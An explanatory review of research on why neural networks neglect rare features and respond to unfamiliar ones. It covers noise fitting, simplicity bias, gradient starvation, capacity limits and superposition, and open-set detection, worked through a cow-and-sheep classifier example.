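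More black cows would help. Both rates have n in the denominator, so the network learns the rare feature faster than the noise when the number of examples containing the feature exceeds the squared length of a noise vector. This takes about √n examples, or 100 in a set of 10,000 pictures. By this estimate 50 black cows are too few, but the calculation ignores constants, so it cannot settle a difference of only a factor of two. Halving the length of the noise vectors would reduce the number of examples needed to 25.

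Zou and colleagues tested the theory on 300 synthetic examples, 10% of which had a rare feature. After 20,000 steps, standard training had learned the common feature well and the rare one much less. There were about 30 rare examples and the squared length of the noise vectors was about 45, so the estimate matches this result. In a similar test in *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, the features of each class had frequencies of 80%, 15% and 5%. Standard training learned only the most frequent one, so even a feature with a frequency of 15% can go unlearned. Both tests used data built to match the theory, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show that the same thing happens with photographs.

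Zou and colleagues use data that differ from photographs. They make the features exactly perpendicular to one another and to the noise, and they assume that the input has many more than n^6 dimensions, so that noise vectors from different examples barely overlap. For n = 10,000, that is more than 10^24 dimensions, while a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph has about 150,000. Their network has only two layers, and they compute every step from the whole training set. They note that other parameter settings would work too.

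### Frequency, simplicity or strength

Both theories compare features that are equally strong and easy to detect, and that differ only in frequency. Other researchers have kept frequency fixed and found that networks still neglect useful features.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which every example contains every feature. They measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes. A linear feature needs one piece, because all the positive examples lie on one side and all the negative ones on the other. A "5-slab" feature needs four, because the classes alternate across five bands.

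In the main experiment, every feature predicted the label perfectly. To find out which ones the trained networks used, Shah and colleagues shuffled the values of a feature among the examples. Shuffling the linear feature reduced performance to chance, but shuffling all the slab features at once made no difference, even to the logits. This held even with 249 slab features and one linear feature. Without the linear feature, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the slab features and reached 100% accuracy. The networks therefore had enough data and capacity to learn the slab features, and failed to use them only when the simpler linear feature was available.

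The networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less reliable. In another dataset, the linear feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each 7-slab feature predicted it perfectly. The networks again did not use the slab features and got about 95% of the test examples right. But they got between 98% and 99.9% of the training examples right, so they must have fitted most of the examples that the linear feature got wrong in some way that did not carry over to new data. This looks much like the noise fitting that Zou and colleagues describe, although here the unused features were in every example.

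For a more realistic test, Shah and colleagues joined pictures from two datasets so that a handwritten 0 always appeared with a car and a handwritten 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks relied on the digit alone. One of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had no digits to use.

So networks can neglect features that aren't rare. But these experiments aren't evidence against an effect of frequency, because they never varied it.

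*Gradient Starvation* (2020) replaces frequency with a more general notion of strength. It uses the *neural tangent kernel* approximation, which treats a very wide network as approximately linear in its weights, so that a fixed matrix describes how each weight affects the output on each example. The paper multiplies this matrix by the labels, then defines the features as the main directions of the result and their strengths as the corresponding singular values. One feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the network's final response to the second. The paper proves that this happens with two features of unequal strength when they overlap slightly in the examples they affect. The theorem applies to the end of training, when a penalty on large weights has made the weights settle at finite values, so training for longer would not remove the starvation.

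A feature's strength depends partly on its frequency. If two features never share an example, each feature's s² is the number of examples that contain it times the squared size of its effect. With effects of equal size, s² is 99 times as large for brown hide as for black. Black hide would be equally strong if its effect were about ten times as large. The same product of count and squared length determines the growth rates in the model of Zou and colleagues, so in both theories a large effect can make up for a feature's rarity.

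The experiments in *Gradient Starvation* provide evidence of varying strength. In one, the points of two classes formed interlocking half-moons. When a straight line could only just separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units used only the horizontal coordinate, although every point also had a vertical one. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation did not change this.

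Another experiment used coloured digits. In the training data, the digit's shape agreed with the label 75% of the time and its colour 85% of the time on average. A standard network scored only 23.7% on test data where the link between colour and label was reversed. This is weak evidence of starvation, because colour was the better clue in training, and even an ideal classifier would have followed it there whenever colour and shape disagreed.

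A third experiment, on photographs of celebrities, is more convincing. The network had to tell blond hair from dark hair, and only 1,387 of about 162,000 training pictures (0.85%) showed blond men. It was right on 94.6% of test pictures overall but on only 40.4% of those showing blond men, the group on which it did worst. The 1,387 examples were not enough to make the network judge these men by their hair. Many of the women were also blond, so only the combination of blond hair and a male face was rare, much like the brown cow on sand in the first section.

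Hermann and colleagues object that this notion of strength mixes up predictivity and availability. They varied the two separately in synthetic data, making a feature more available by scaling up its effect on the input. As with the circles and squares, networks favoured the more available feature, and when the difference in availability was large enough, they preferred it even if it was less predictive. This bias increased with network depth and was much smaller in networks without a nonlinear activation function.

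They also derive this difference for wide two-layer networks, where the bias towards available features appears with the common ReLU activation but not in a linear network. In their formula, the ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of availability and μ, where μ is the distance of the class averages from zero. Since μ is 1.28 for a feature with 90% predictivity and 1.04 for one with 85%, the network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature is more than about 1.24 times as available as the other. But the two sensitivities first differ in the ninth derivative of their measure, so the proof establishes the direction of the bias but gives little indication of its size.

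Experiments with photographs gave similar results. Hermann and colleagues trained a network to classify birds, varying how well the background predicted the type of bird while keeping the bird itself 99% predictive. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in front of misleading backgrounds fell much further than it would for an ideal classifier. Reducing the area of the background or removing its colour improved accuracy.

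Frequency, strength and simplicity all seem to affect how fast gradient descent learns a feature. Most of these experiments vary one and fix the others, so their results are compatible. Black hide is at a disadvantage only because it is rare, but we usually do not know which of the three factors slows the learning of a natural feature. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that a network can perform worse on a group because that group is more complex for it to classify. This can happen even when the groups have equal numbers of examples, so balancing a dataset would not fix it.

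The best evidence on the effect of frequency alone is Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, in which the networks learned even the hard features when they were rare. The networks had to report each feature separately, so learning one feature could not reduce the loss on another. This result fits the theory of gradient starvation, in which rarity slows learning but seriously hinders it only when something else fits the same examples.

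It is difficult to apply any of this to photographs without defining their features. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations relied on partly synthetic data because there was no general definition of a feature. They supply one for networks with a single hidden layer. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) says that shortcut features still have no unified formal definition.

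### Theory that relaxes the assumptions

The noise-fitting theory may be least realistic in how it treats noise. In the model of Zou and colleagues, the noise patches carry no information about the class, so fitting them cannot help with new examples. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, point out that models of this kind predict harmful overfitting on long-tailed data, whereas large networks rarely show it. They attribute the mismatch to the assumption that noise is the same in every class. When they let it differ between classes, they show theoretically that a network can use the "noise" to classify long-tailed examples more accurately. Experiments on synthetic and real data support this. For example, a network fitting the "noise" in a picture of a black cow might learn the shape of the legs, which other cows share. It could then classify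 many new black cows correctly without having learned black hide.

Zhou and colleagues find that memorisation and feature learning can also occur together in a linear model. They trained it on 1,000 examples with 10,000 dimensions until it fitted the data almost perfectly. The error on the long-tail features was roughly proportional to the noise level, although many of those features appeared only once. This result probably differs from that of Zou and colleagues because updates in a linear model add up instead of compounding. Each time the model fits an example, part of the update goes to the rare feature, however fast the noise is growing. How badly noise crowds out a rare feature in a deep network may therefore depend on how close the network's training is to compound growth, which we can't determine from either model.

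It is also doubtful that the matrix in *Gradient Starvation* stays fixed during training. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) explains that when a network can separate the classes perfectly, the usual classification loss keeps falling as the logits grow towards infinity. It cites a 2025 result that the kernel, which *Gradient Starvation* assumes is constant, can then diverge too. The weight penalty in *Gradient Starvation* keeps the logits finite, but the analysis assumes that the penalty is small. The 2026 paper also shows that changing the optimisation problem can keep the kernel nearly constant, so the starvation theorem may be more accurate for modified training than for ordinary training.

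*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) applies the idea to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It argues that the loss curves more steeply along the directions in weight space that encode syntax than along those that encode meaning. Near a minimum, the gradient along each direction is the curvature times the remaining distance to the minimum. If the distances are similar and the curvature is 100 times as great for syntax, the gradient is also about 100 times as great. The paper calls this gradient starvation, but its approximation doesn't include the competition for the same loss that slows the learning of the ear tag. In that approximation, the curvatures are fixed and the directions do not affect one another, so meaning would be learned just as slowly if the network already knew all the syntax.

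Huang and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about common features. In their model, the updates for common tasks become weak once the network has learned them, which *helps* rare tasks by making any spare width available to them. The two results apply to different cases. The gradient for the ear tag comes only from pictures of brown cows, so it shrinks as the loss on those pictures falls. Black hide has its own pictures, so weaker updates from brown cows don't hinder learning it, and may help if the network has spare width.

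## The case that limited capacity goes to common features

A layer of width N passes only N numbers to the next layer. If the data contain more useful features than the layer can hold, training favours those that most reduce the average loss. A feature that matters in few examples has little effect on that average. On this view, a network misses black cows because common features have taken up the layer's capacity, and training longer or on more data with the same proportion of black cows would not help.

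### Ranking features by utility

Huang and colleagues derive this result for a linear network that learns several regression tasks at once. The input x is a list of random numbers. Task k makes up a share π_k of the training examples, and its answers depend on certain directions in the input, called its features. The strength s_kj of feature j in task k is the average squared error that discarding that direction causes on the task. All the features are perpendicular to one another.

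The network compresses x to N numbers by projecting it onto N perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix U. A separate linear decoder for each task then computes the answer from those N numbers. If every decoder is as good as possible, the average loss is

L(U) = Tr(M) − Tr(UᵀMU), with M = Σ π_k C_k

Here C_k is the matrix whose eigenvectors are task k's features and whose eigenvalues are their strengths, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues. The first term is the loss of a network that keeps no features, and the second is how much the chosen directions reduce that loss. Because the features are perpendicular, the eigenvalues of M are the features' utilities, π_k·s_kj. The loss is lowest when U contains the N features with the highest utilities, so a network of width N keeps those and discards the rest.

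Suppose a common task has frequency 0.95, a rare task has frequency 0.05, and the j-th feature of each task has strength 1/j².

| Rank | Feature | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first | 0.950 |
| 2 | Common task, second | 0.238 |
| 3 | Common task, third | 0.106 |
| 4 | Common task, fourth | 0.059 |
| 5 | Rare task, first | 0.050 |
| 6 | Common task, fifth | 0.038 |

A network of width 4 learns four common features and nothing of the rare task. Its fourth direction removes 3.8% of the common task's total loss. Using that direction for the first rare feature instead would remove 61% of the rare task's total loss but raise the average loss, because the common task has 19 times as many examples. A network needs width 5 to learn the first rare feature and width 10 to learn the second, which has a utility of 0.0125 and comes after eight common features.

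With these strengths, the first rare feature displaces the N-th common one when the rare task's frequency exceeds 1/(N² + 1). This threshold is 50% at width 1, 10% at width 3, 5.9% at width 4 and 1% at width 10. At width 4, raising the rare task's frequency from 5% to 6% would therefore be enough for the rare feature to displace a common one, without any extra width.

A network can also learn a strong rare feature before a weak common one. Huang and colleagues tested this with 32 tasks, making the rarer tasks more complex, so that the number of directions needed to capture 90% of a task's signal rose from 2 to 12. Frequency alone then no longer determined the order of learning, and the network learned the third feature of the rarest task before some of the later features of more common tasks.

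In the simplest test, each of the 32 tasks had one feature, all the features were equally strong, and the k-th task's frequency was proportional to 1/k². The theory predicts that a network needs width k to learn the k-th task. The trained networks matched this prediction as closely as the tested widths allowed.

The networks received new random examples at every step, so they never ran out of data. In the main experiment, Huang and colleagues extended training from 100,000 steps to a million, but the loss on tasks that did not fit was still about what the network would get by always guessing the average answer. This failure therefore differs from one caused by a shortage of examples, and from the simplest form of gradient starvation, which only delays learning.

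In this model, a feature is rare if few answers depend on it, even though every input contains some amount of every direction. Black hide is rare in a slightly different sense, because it is absent from most pictures. A nonlinear network can use that absence, as in the models of superposition below.

### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

The ranking describes the best solution but not how training reaches it. A network of width 4 receives rare examples throughout training, and each one moves its weights slightly towards the first rare feature, but these movements do not add up.

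Suppose the network has learned the four common features, and a rare example turns the weakest of its four directions by a small angle θ towards the rare feature. Huang and colleagues show that the average loss changes by

ΔL = (μ_N − u_r)·sin²θ

where μ_N is the utility of the weakest common feature that the network keeps and u_r is the utility of the rare feature. At width 4, the bracket is 0.059 − 0.050. This is positive, so later gradient steps turn the direction back. At width 5, the weakest common feature has a utility of only 0.038. Turning towards the rare feature now lowers the loss, so gradient descent continues until the rare feature has replaced the common one.

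In a network with a single unit and two equally strong tasks, the weights quickly turn back towards the common feature. Let θ be the angle of the unit's weight vector, measured from the common feature towards the rare one, and let η be the learning rate. A step on the common task changes θ by about −η·sin 2θ, and a step on the rare task changes it by the opposite amount. When θ is small, a common step therefore multiplies it by about 1 − 2η and a rare step by about 1 + 2η. If η = 0.01 and the rare task has a frequency of 5%, there are 19 common steps for each rare one, and together these 20 steps multiply θ by 1.02 × 0.98¹⁹ ≈ 0.70. After ten such cycles, less than 3% of the angle is left. Huang and colleagues simulated a similar case with frequencies of 90% and 10%. The common task dominated when there was one unit, but when there were two, each specialised in a different task.

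Width also reduces overwriting by limiting the gradient from the common tasks. A task changes the weights only through the part of its signal that the network has not yet captured. If δ is the total utility of the common features still missing, and μ_1 is the utility of the strongest common feature, the gradient from the common tasks is at most 2√(μ_1·δ) in size. In the two-task example, this limit falls from 0.89 when the network has captured four common features to 0.19 when it has captured 100.

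The limit is loose, however. Once the network has converged to the four best common features, the common task's gradient is exactly zero even at width 4, and it becomes nonzero again only when a rare example changes the weights. Comparing utilities therefore better predicts whether a rare feature will last.

Huang and colleagues studied forgetting separately from frequency by withholding the rarest of 32 tasks for a fixed number of steps and then putting all the missed examples into one batch. The task's overall frequency stayed at about 0.06%. The batch of 512 contained about 20 rare examples after a gap of 64 steps and about 390 after 1,280 steps.

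In narrow networks, the representation picked up some of the rare task at each injection and lost nearly all of it before the next. Huang and colleagues call this an update-and-forget loop. Wider networks kept enough between injections for the gains to accumulate. By the end of training, longer gaps had weakened the rare task's signal at every width, but much more in narrow networks. The researchers also found that longer gaps hindered learning in OLMo, a family of open language models.

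The ranking by utility cannot explain the effect of the gap between examples, because the utilities were the same in every run. When the tasks also differed in complexity, networks of medium width learned the lowest-utility task only if the gaps were short. A network may therefore have room for a feature but fail to learn it because its examples are too far apart.

Part of the effect may come from capping the size of each gradient during training. One batch with 390 rare examples may then move the weights less in total than the same examples spread over many batches. But this would not explain why narrow networks lost the signal between injections.

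### Storing more features than dimensions

The network in Huang and colleagues' theory is linear, so it can keep at most N features. A nonlinear network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called *superposition*. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this with a small network that compresses a list of features x and then reconstructs it:

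h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature is 0 in most examples and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with 0.

Two features can share one dimension if the network stores them in opposite directions, as h = x_1 − x_2. It recovers the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). If the first has the value 0.8 and the second is absent, h is 0.8 and the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which are both correct. If the second is also present with the value 0.3, h is 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0, which are both wrong. The network therefore makes errors only when both features appear in the same example. If each appears independently in 5% of examples, both appear in 0.25%.

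The ReLU is essential. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), explains that in this case every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. With a ReLU, the unexplained share approaches zero as the features become rarer.

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

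### Cheap to store, but of little value

A rare feature contributes little to the average loss, so a network gains little by storing it, even though superposition seems to favour rare features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes them as natural candidates for superposition and says that frequent features may need cleaner directions.

We can compare the cost and the benefit in the one-dimensional example. Let the first feature appear in a share p_1 of examples and the second in a share p_2, and set the biases to zero. If the network ignores the second feature, its loss is p_2/3, because the average square of a random number between 0 and 1 is 1/3. If it stores the second feature opposite the first, it makes errors only in the share p_1·p_2 of examples where they collide. The total squared error in a collision also averages 1/3, so the loss is p_1·p_2/3. Storing the second feature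 therefore reduces the loss by

p_2·(1 − p_1)/3

If the second feature becomes ten times rarer, the number of collisions and the benefit both fall to a tenth. The fraction of the benefit lost to collisions is still p_1, the frequency of the first feature. If several features could be placed opposite the first, the network would reduce its loss most by representing the most frequent of them there.

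Rarity affects which features should share a dimension. Suppose a network has two dimensions for three features with frequencies of 50%, 10% and 10%. Making the two rare features share a dimension adds 0.1 × 0.1/3 = 0.003 to the loss, while making the common feature share with a rare one adds 0.017. So the common feature should have its own dimension, as *From Approximation to Emergence* suggests.

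Elhage and colleagues observed a network dropping a feature because it was rare. The network stored five equally important features, each present in 5% of examples, as directions that formed a pentagon in two dimensions. As the researchers made one feature rarer, the other four directions moved closer to it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution changed abruptly to one that dropped the rare feature and stored the other four as two opposite pairs.

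### The width at which every feature fits

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) calculated when a much larger version of this network drops features in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*. Their data have n equally important features. On average, E of them are present in each example, with values between 0 and 2. In the basic case, all features are equally frequent. The networks again received new examples at every step.

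Narrow networks stored some of the features and gave the rest directions of almost zero length, even though all the features were statistically identical. The stored features still outnumbered the dimensions. As width increased, the networks stored more features, until at a critical width they stored all of them.

The critical width depends on two kinds of error. Dropping a feature costs about (4/3)·E/n, whatever the width. Storing it exposes it to interference from the other features in the same example, which costs about (2/3)·(E²/(n·m))·ln(n/E) when a network of width m stores every feature. For n = 10,000 and E = 50, dropping a feature costs 0.0067 and storing it costs about 0.88/m, so the two costs are equal at a width of about 132. The critical width is twice as large, because each stored feature also increases the interference on all the others:

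m* ≈ E·ln(n/E) = 50 × ln 200 ≈ 265

The formula's constant factor is 1 here but differs for other distributions of feature values. The formula is exact only in the limit of very large networks and very sparse data. With these values of n and E, Guo and colleagues report that their trained networks store all the features at widths of 350 and above. By either figure, a few hundred dimensions can hold 10,000 features.

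The critical width depends much more on the number of features present at once (E) than on the total number of features (n). Doubling n from 10,000 to 20,000 with E fixed at 50 raises the critical width from 265 to 300. Doubling E to 100 with n fixed at 10,000 raises it to 461.

Guo and colleagues then made some features more frequent than others. Networks stored the frequent features first and the rarest last, in line with the one-dimensional calculation. The frequent features also took up more of the space and had less interference. The critical width increases as the frequencies become more unequal, so 265 is too low for long-tailed data with the same n and E. Rarity thus helps a network store many features in total, but below the critical width the rare ones are the most likely to be missing.

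The clear division between stored and dropped features disappears when the frequencies are very unequal. When the i-th feature's frequency was proportional to 1/i^ε, Guo and colleagues found a distinct transition only up to an ε of about 1, the value for Zipf's law. At ε = 2, the lengths of the feature directions varied continuously, with no gap between the two groups.

### What limited capacity leaves unexplained

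A small network can often represent the solution that it fails to learn. If the width-4 network in the two-task example trained only on the rare task, it would keep four rare features and remove 87% of that task's loss. Huang and colleagues likewise note that their own small networks could represent each task separately. Limited capacity forces a network to leave something out, but it explains the failure only in combination with a loss that averages over examples, which determines what is left out. Huang and colleagues present their account as complementary to explanations based on what networks can represent or how efficiently they use data.

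In many cases, limited capacity may not be the problem. The last layer of the cow-and-sheep network needs only one direction, because it can represent brown and black hide together as evidence for "cow". In the models of superposition, networks are trained to reconstruct every feature separately, which a classifier doesn't need to do. Limited capacity would explain why the network misses black cows only if an earlier layer were too narrow to detect black hide. Shah and colleagues' networks also had enough capacity to learn the slab features they didn't use. Limited capacity is a more plausible explanation for a network that has to learn thousands of different tasks.

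Even when a network has room to store a feature, later layers may be unable to use it. Suppose a layer stores brown and black hide in opposite directions. The two never appear on the same animal, so they don't interfere with each other, and a ReLU could read both perfectly. But a linear next step that counts brown hide as evidence for "cow" will count black hide as evidence for "sheep". According to Shi and colleagues, a linear decoder that can recover every combination of E present features needs a width nearly proportional to E². For E = 50, ignoring constants, that is about 2,500, nearly ten times the critical width. They also cite a proof that, for certain families of tasks, computing the answers takes more width than storing them.

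The critical width calculation assumes that features occur independently. In real data, many features occur together, which can raise or lower the width needed. Elhage and colleagues found that when two features always appeared together and space was short, the network merged them into one direction. Two rare features could then take up the space of one, although the network could no longer tell them apart. Guo and colleagues found that a different kind of dependence, which made the number of features per example vary more, raised the critical width. But they note that if all features appeared together, a single direction could be enough.

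Researchers also can't calculate a reliable critical width for an ordinary trained network, because they don't know which features it has or how many. They often estimate these features with *sparse autoencoders*, networks that learn to rewrite each set of activations as a combination of a few directions. Shi and colleagues warn that these estimates are hard to check. On several standard tests, autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones.

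In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) used such estimates to look for capacity limits in image classifiers trained on pictures deliberately altered to cause mistakes. The effective number of features rose when the task was simple and the network had ample capacity, but fell when the task was harder or capacity was tighter. This suggests that a lack of capacity can reduce the number of features outside toy models too.

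However, the measure does not show whether the lost features were rare. It weights each feature by its share of the total activation, so rare features count for little. If a layer has 1,000 equally active features, adding one that is a hundredth as active raises the effective number by only about 0.06. A network could lose many rare features with almost no change in the measure.

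## Features that the training data never taught

An out-of-distribution feature is the limiting case of a rare or useless one, because its frequency or its usefulness in the training data is zero. The explanations so far address why a network fails to use evidence in its training data. This section covers how a network responds when it encounters a feature for which the data contain no evidence.

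### What the gradient leaves alone

Suppose someone shows the cow-and-sheep network a blue cow, and the earlier layers happen to have a feature, h_blue, that detects blue hide. None of the 10,000 training pictures contained blue hide, so h_blue was 0 for all of them. The slope for its weight is the average of (p − y)·h_blue, so it was also 0 at every step. Longer training or a wider layer would not have changed that.

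Daylight has the opposite problem, since its *h* is 1 in every picture. Its slope is the average of p − y, which is also the slope for a *bias*, a constant that the network adds to the logit. Daylight and the bias have the same effect on every training picture, so the training data don't determine how the logit should change when the network is tested at night.

Suppose that half the cow pictures and half the sheep pictures contain a fence. At the start of training, the 2,500 cow pictures with fences push the fence's weight up, and the 2,500 sheep pictures with fences push it down equally hard. A single batch may contain more fenced cows than fenced sheep and move the weight up, but the next batch is as likely to move it down as up.

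In the first layer, each unit multiplies the pixels by its weights, and every gradient step adds some combination of training pictures to those weights. These steps don't change the unit's response to a pattern that is perpendicular to every training picture. The response stays at its random starting value, which is rarely zero, differs from one training run to the next, and has no relation to any label. *Weight decay*, the common practice of shrinking all weights slightly at each step, gradually removes this response. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0001, each step multiplies the response by 0.99999, and after 500,000 steps less than 1% is left.

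But almost no real pattern is perpendicular to all the training pictures. The blue cow has legs, ears and the outline of a cow, and even stripes are made of edges. A network therefore responds to most new things through detectors it learned for something else.

### The familiarity hypothesis

Researchers have studied this mostly through *open-set recognition*, in which a network has to classify objects from known classes and flag objects from new ones. A simple method flags an image if its highest logit is low. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that this works mainly because the network detects the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. A new object has fewer of the features that count towards any known class, so even its highest logit tends to be low.

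In one experiment, a network was trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Images from those six classes produced an activation above 1 in about ten features on average, compared with about six features for images from the other four classes.

To find out whether the missing features described the object or its background, Dietterich and Guyer trained another network on eight classes, such as dogs, trains and boats, and held out seven, such as cats, buses and sofas. They blurred only the object in each test image of a known class and recorded how each activation changed. If blurring a dog weakened a feature, that feature depended at least partly on the dog.

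They then looked at images of the held-out classes. In the image with the lowest top logit, weak responses from features that normally indicate the predicted class lowered the logit by 6.2 compared with a typical known image. Features that the object normally suppresses, and that count against the class, lowered it by another 1.1. The other two groups of object features together contributed less than 0.2. Across all 857 images of new objects, the first group accounted for nearly all the variation in the score.

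A logit can only be a sum over learned features, so this experiment could not have found a separate detector for new objects. It does show that the drop came from the object's features, not from an unusual background.

Dietterich and Guyer also tested three predictions. They measured detection by the *AUROC*, the chance that a method ranks a random new object as less familiar than a random known one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

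- **Hiding a known object should make it look new.** When they blurred the known objects, the AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54.
- **Learning more features should help.** A network trained on ten classes of CIFAR-100 reached 0.757. Training it on 80 additional classes, which were neither the known classes nor the new ones, raised this to 0.886.
- **The top logit should beat the Mahalanobis method.** That method measures how far an image's activations lie from the average of the nearest known class, and it counts features that are irrelevant to that class. On CIFAR-10 it scored 0.597, against 0.883 for the top logit.

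The last result does not extend to larger models. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared detection methods on 44 ImageNet models, setting each threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed. On average, 49.0% of unfamiliar images also passed with the top logit, compared with 42.5% with the Mahalanobis method. Scaling every activation vector to the same length before applying the Mahalanobis method reduced this to 34.9%. Many of these models were pretrained on larger image collections, which may have taught them features of objects outside the known classes. The activations in such models evidently contain information about unfamiliarity that the top logit does not reflect.

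### New objects with familiar features

If the familiarity hypothesis is right, a network should fail to detect that an object is new if it has enough familiar features. Suppose a typical cow has ten familiar features that each add 1 to the "cow" logit, and the system flags any image whose top logit is below 7. An animal with six of these features gets a logit of 6, so the system flags it. An animal with nine of them and five features absent from the training images gets about 9, because the weights on the new features are close to zero. The system accepts it as a cow, and would still do so if the animal had more new features.

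A photograph of a cow beside a wolf would get the full score of 10. Dietterich and Guyer describe this case of two objects in one image but do not test it. They suggest locating the objects first and scoring each one separately.

*From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a related problem, the "familiarity trap," in which networks confidently mistake new categories for similar known ones. Consistent with this, the top logit's AUROC in Dietterich and Guyer's ImageNet test was 0.818 on an easier set of new categories and 0.732 on a harder one.

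*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2023) tested whether a system could catch more of these objects by also looking for what the network had failed to use. In the task, one class is normal and everything else is an anomaly. The familiarity score is the distance from an image's activations to those of the two nearest normal training images.

The novelty score comes from a *B-cos network*, whose whole computation on a given image reduces to a single set of weights. The more closely those weights line up with the image, the more of the image the network has used. The score is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the weights and the image.

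In the hardest test, each CIFAR-10 class in turn served as the normal data, and the anomalies came from the CIFAR-100 class most difficult to tell apart from it.

| Normal class | Anomalies | Accuracy with familiarity only | With novelty added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Wolves | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Bird | Kangaroos | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Deer | Kangaroos | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Cat | Rabbits | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Truck | Pick-up trucks | 0.83 | 0.83 |

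In five of the ten classes, accuracy rose by at most 0.01. Sivaprasad and Fritz also report up to 40% fewer missed anomalies across three benchmarks, but in their results section they describe this as a reduction in false alarms. They chose the best threshold for each class with hindsight, so a deployed system would probably gain less.

The gains for dogs and birds support the prediction that familiarity alone misses some new objects. But for anomalies this similar to the normal class, Sivaprasad and Fritz computed the novelty score from activations late in the network, not from pixels. The network had not simply failed to detect the unused information, because that information had passed through most of the layers.

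### The attenuation hypothesis

In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) propose that the last layer discards information that could reveal a new object. Each class has its own weights in that layer, and training makes many of them small because a feature that identifies one class is often irrelevant to another. The small weights help the network tell known classes apart, but they also suppress the activations that carry this information.

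Suppose a network that classifies many animals has learned to detect curled horns from pictures of rams. A brown goat may strongly activate the horn detector, but if the weight from horns to "cow" is 0.01, an activation of 5 adds only 0.05 to the "cow" logit. The goat's brown hide could still make that logit high.

Rabinowitz and colleagues compared 40 images of a class known to a large image network with the 40 unfamiliar images that the network most confidently assigned to that class. The logit barely separated the two groups, averaging 8.96 for the known images and 8.14 for the unfamiliar ones. Their score, COSTARR, compares an image's activations, both before and after multiplication by the weights, with the averages for the predicted class, then multiplies the similarity by a rescaled logit. It averaged 0.65 for the known images and 0.37 for the unfamiliar ones.

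They then removed parts of the score to see which ones mattered. They measured performance by the area under a curve, which is larger when the model classifies known images correctly while accepting few unfamiliar ones. These are the results on NINCO, a set of unfamiliar images whose makers checked that it contained no ImageNet objects.

| What the score uses | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXtV2-H | Hiera-H |
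|---|---|---|---|
| Activations after weighting only | 0.365 | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Activations before weighting only | 0.681 | 0.773 | 0.809 |
| Both, without the logit | 0.690 | 0.775 | 0.809 |
| Full COSTARR score | 0.699 | 0.782 | 0.812 |

The activations before weighting were much more useful in ResNet-50, the oldest and smallest of the three networks. In the other two, the choice of activations made almost no difference, and the full score was at most 0.01 better than the weighted activations alone on all four test sets. Even the ResNet-50 result is hard to interpret, because the reduced versions also chose the class by similarity instead of by logit. The low ResNet-50 figure may therefore partly reflect more errors on known images.

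The top logit scored 0.735 on ConvNeXtV2-H and 0.706 on Hiera-H in the same test. The weighted activations do better, although the logit is their sum plus a bias. In these two networks, most of the information seems to be lost when the last layer adds up the weighted activations, rather than when small weights shrink them. A cow with a strong hide activation and no hoof activation can have the same total as an ordinary cow, but the individual values still show the difference.

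The two hypotheses are compatible. The familiarity hypothesis describes what makes a logit fall, and the attenuation hypothesis explains why an unusual activation often fails to lower it. The attenuation hypothesis does not imply that a network learns features absent from its training data. Rabinowitz and colleagues found that every feature in the last layer has a high weight for at least one known class, so the horn detector can respond to a goat because the network learned to detect horns from rams. A feature that shares nothing with the training data would not reach the last layer in any useful form.

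### Drift towards a constant answer

When an input activates few familiar features, something else must determine its logits. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions often approach the *optimal constant solution*, the single answer that would minimize average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier, this is the share of each class in the training data, so for the cow pictures it is 50% cow and 50% sheep.

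If the three-colour network has zero weight on black hide, it gives its constant answer for a black cow. But if 90% of the training pictures had been cows, that answer would be "90% cow", so reverting to the constant answer doesn't necessarily indicate much uncertainty.

Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets of images and text. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The easier the two were to distinguish, the closer the network's predictions generally came to the constant. For one dataset of product reviews, they kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks are often less confident when they are wrong, so this choice may have exaggerated the trend.

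Classifiers could show the same pattern merely because their outputs shrink, so Kang and colleagues also trained networks to predict a number and a variance. The optimal constant answer for this task has a high variance, and the predicted variance grew as the inputs became less familiar.

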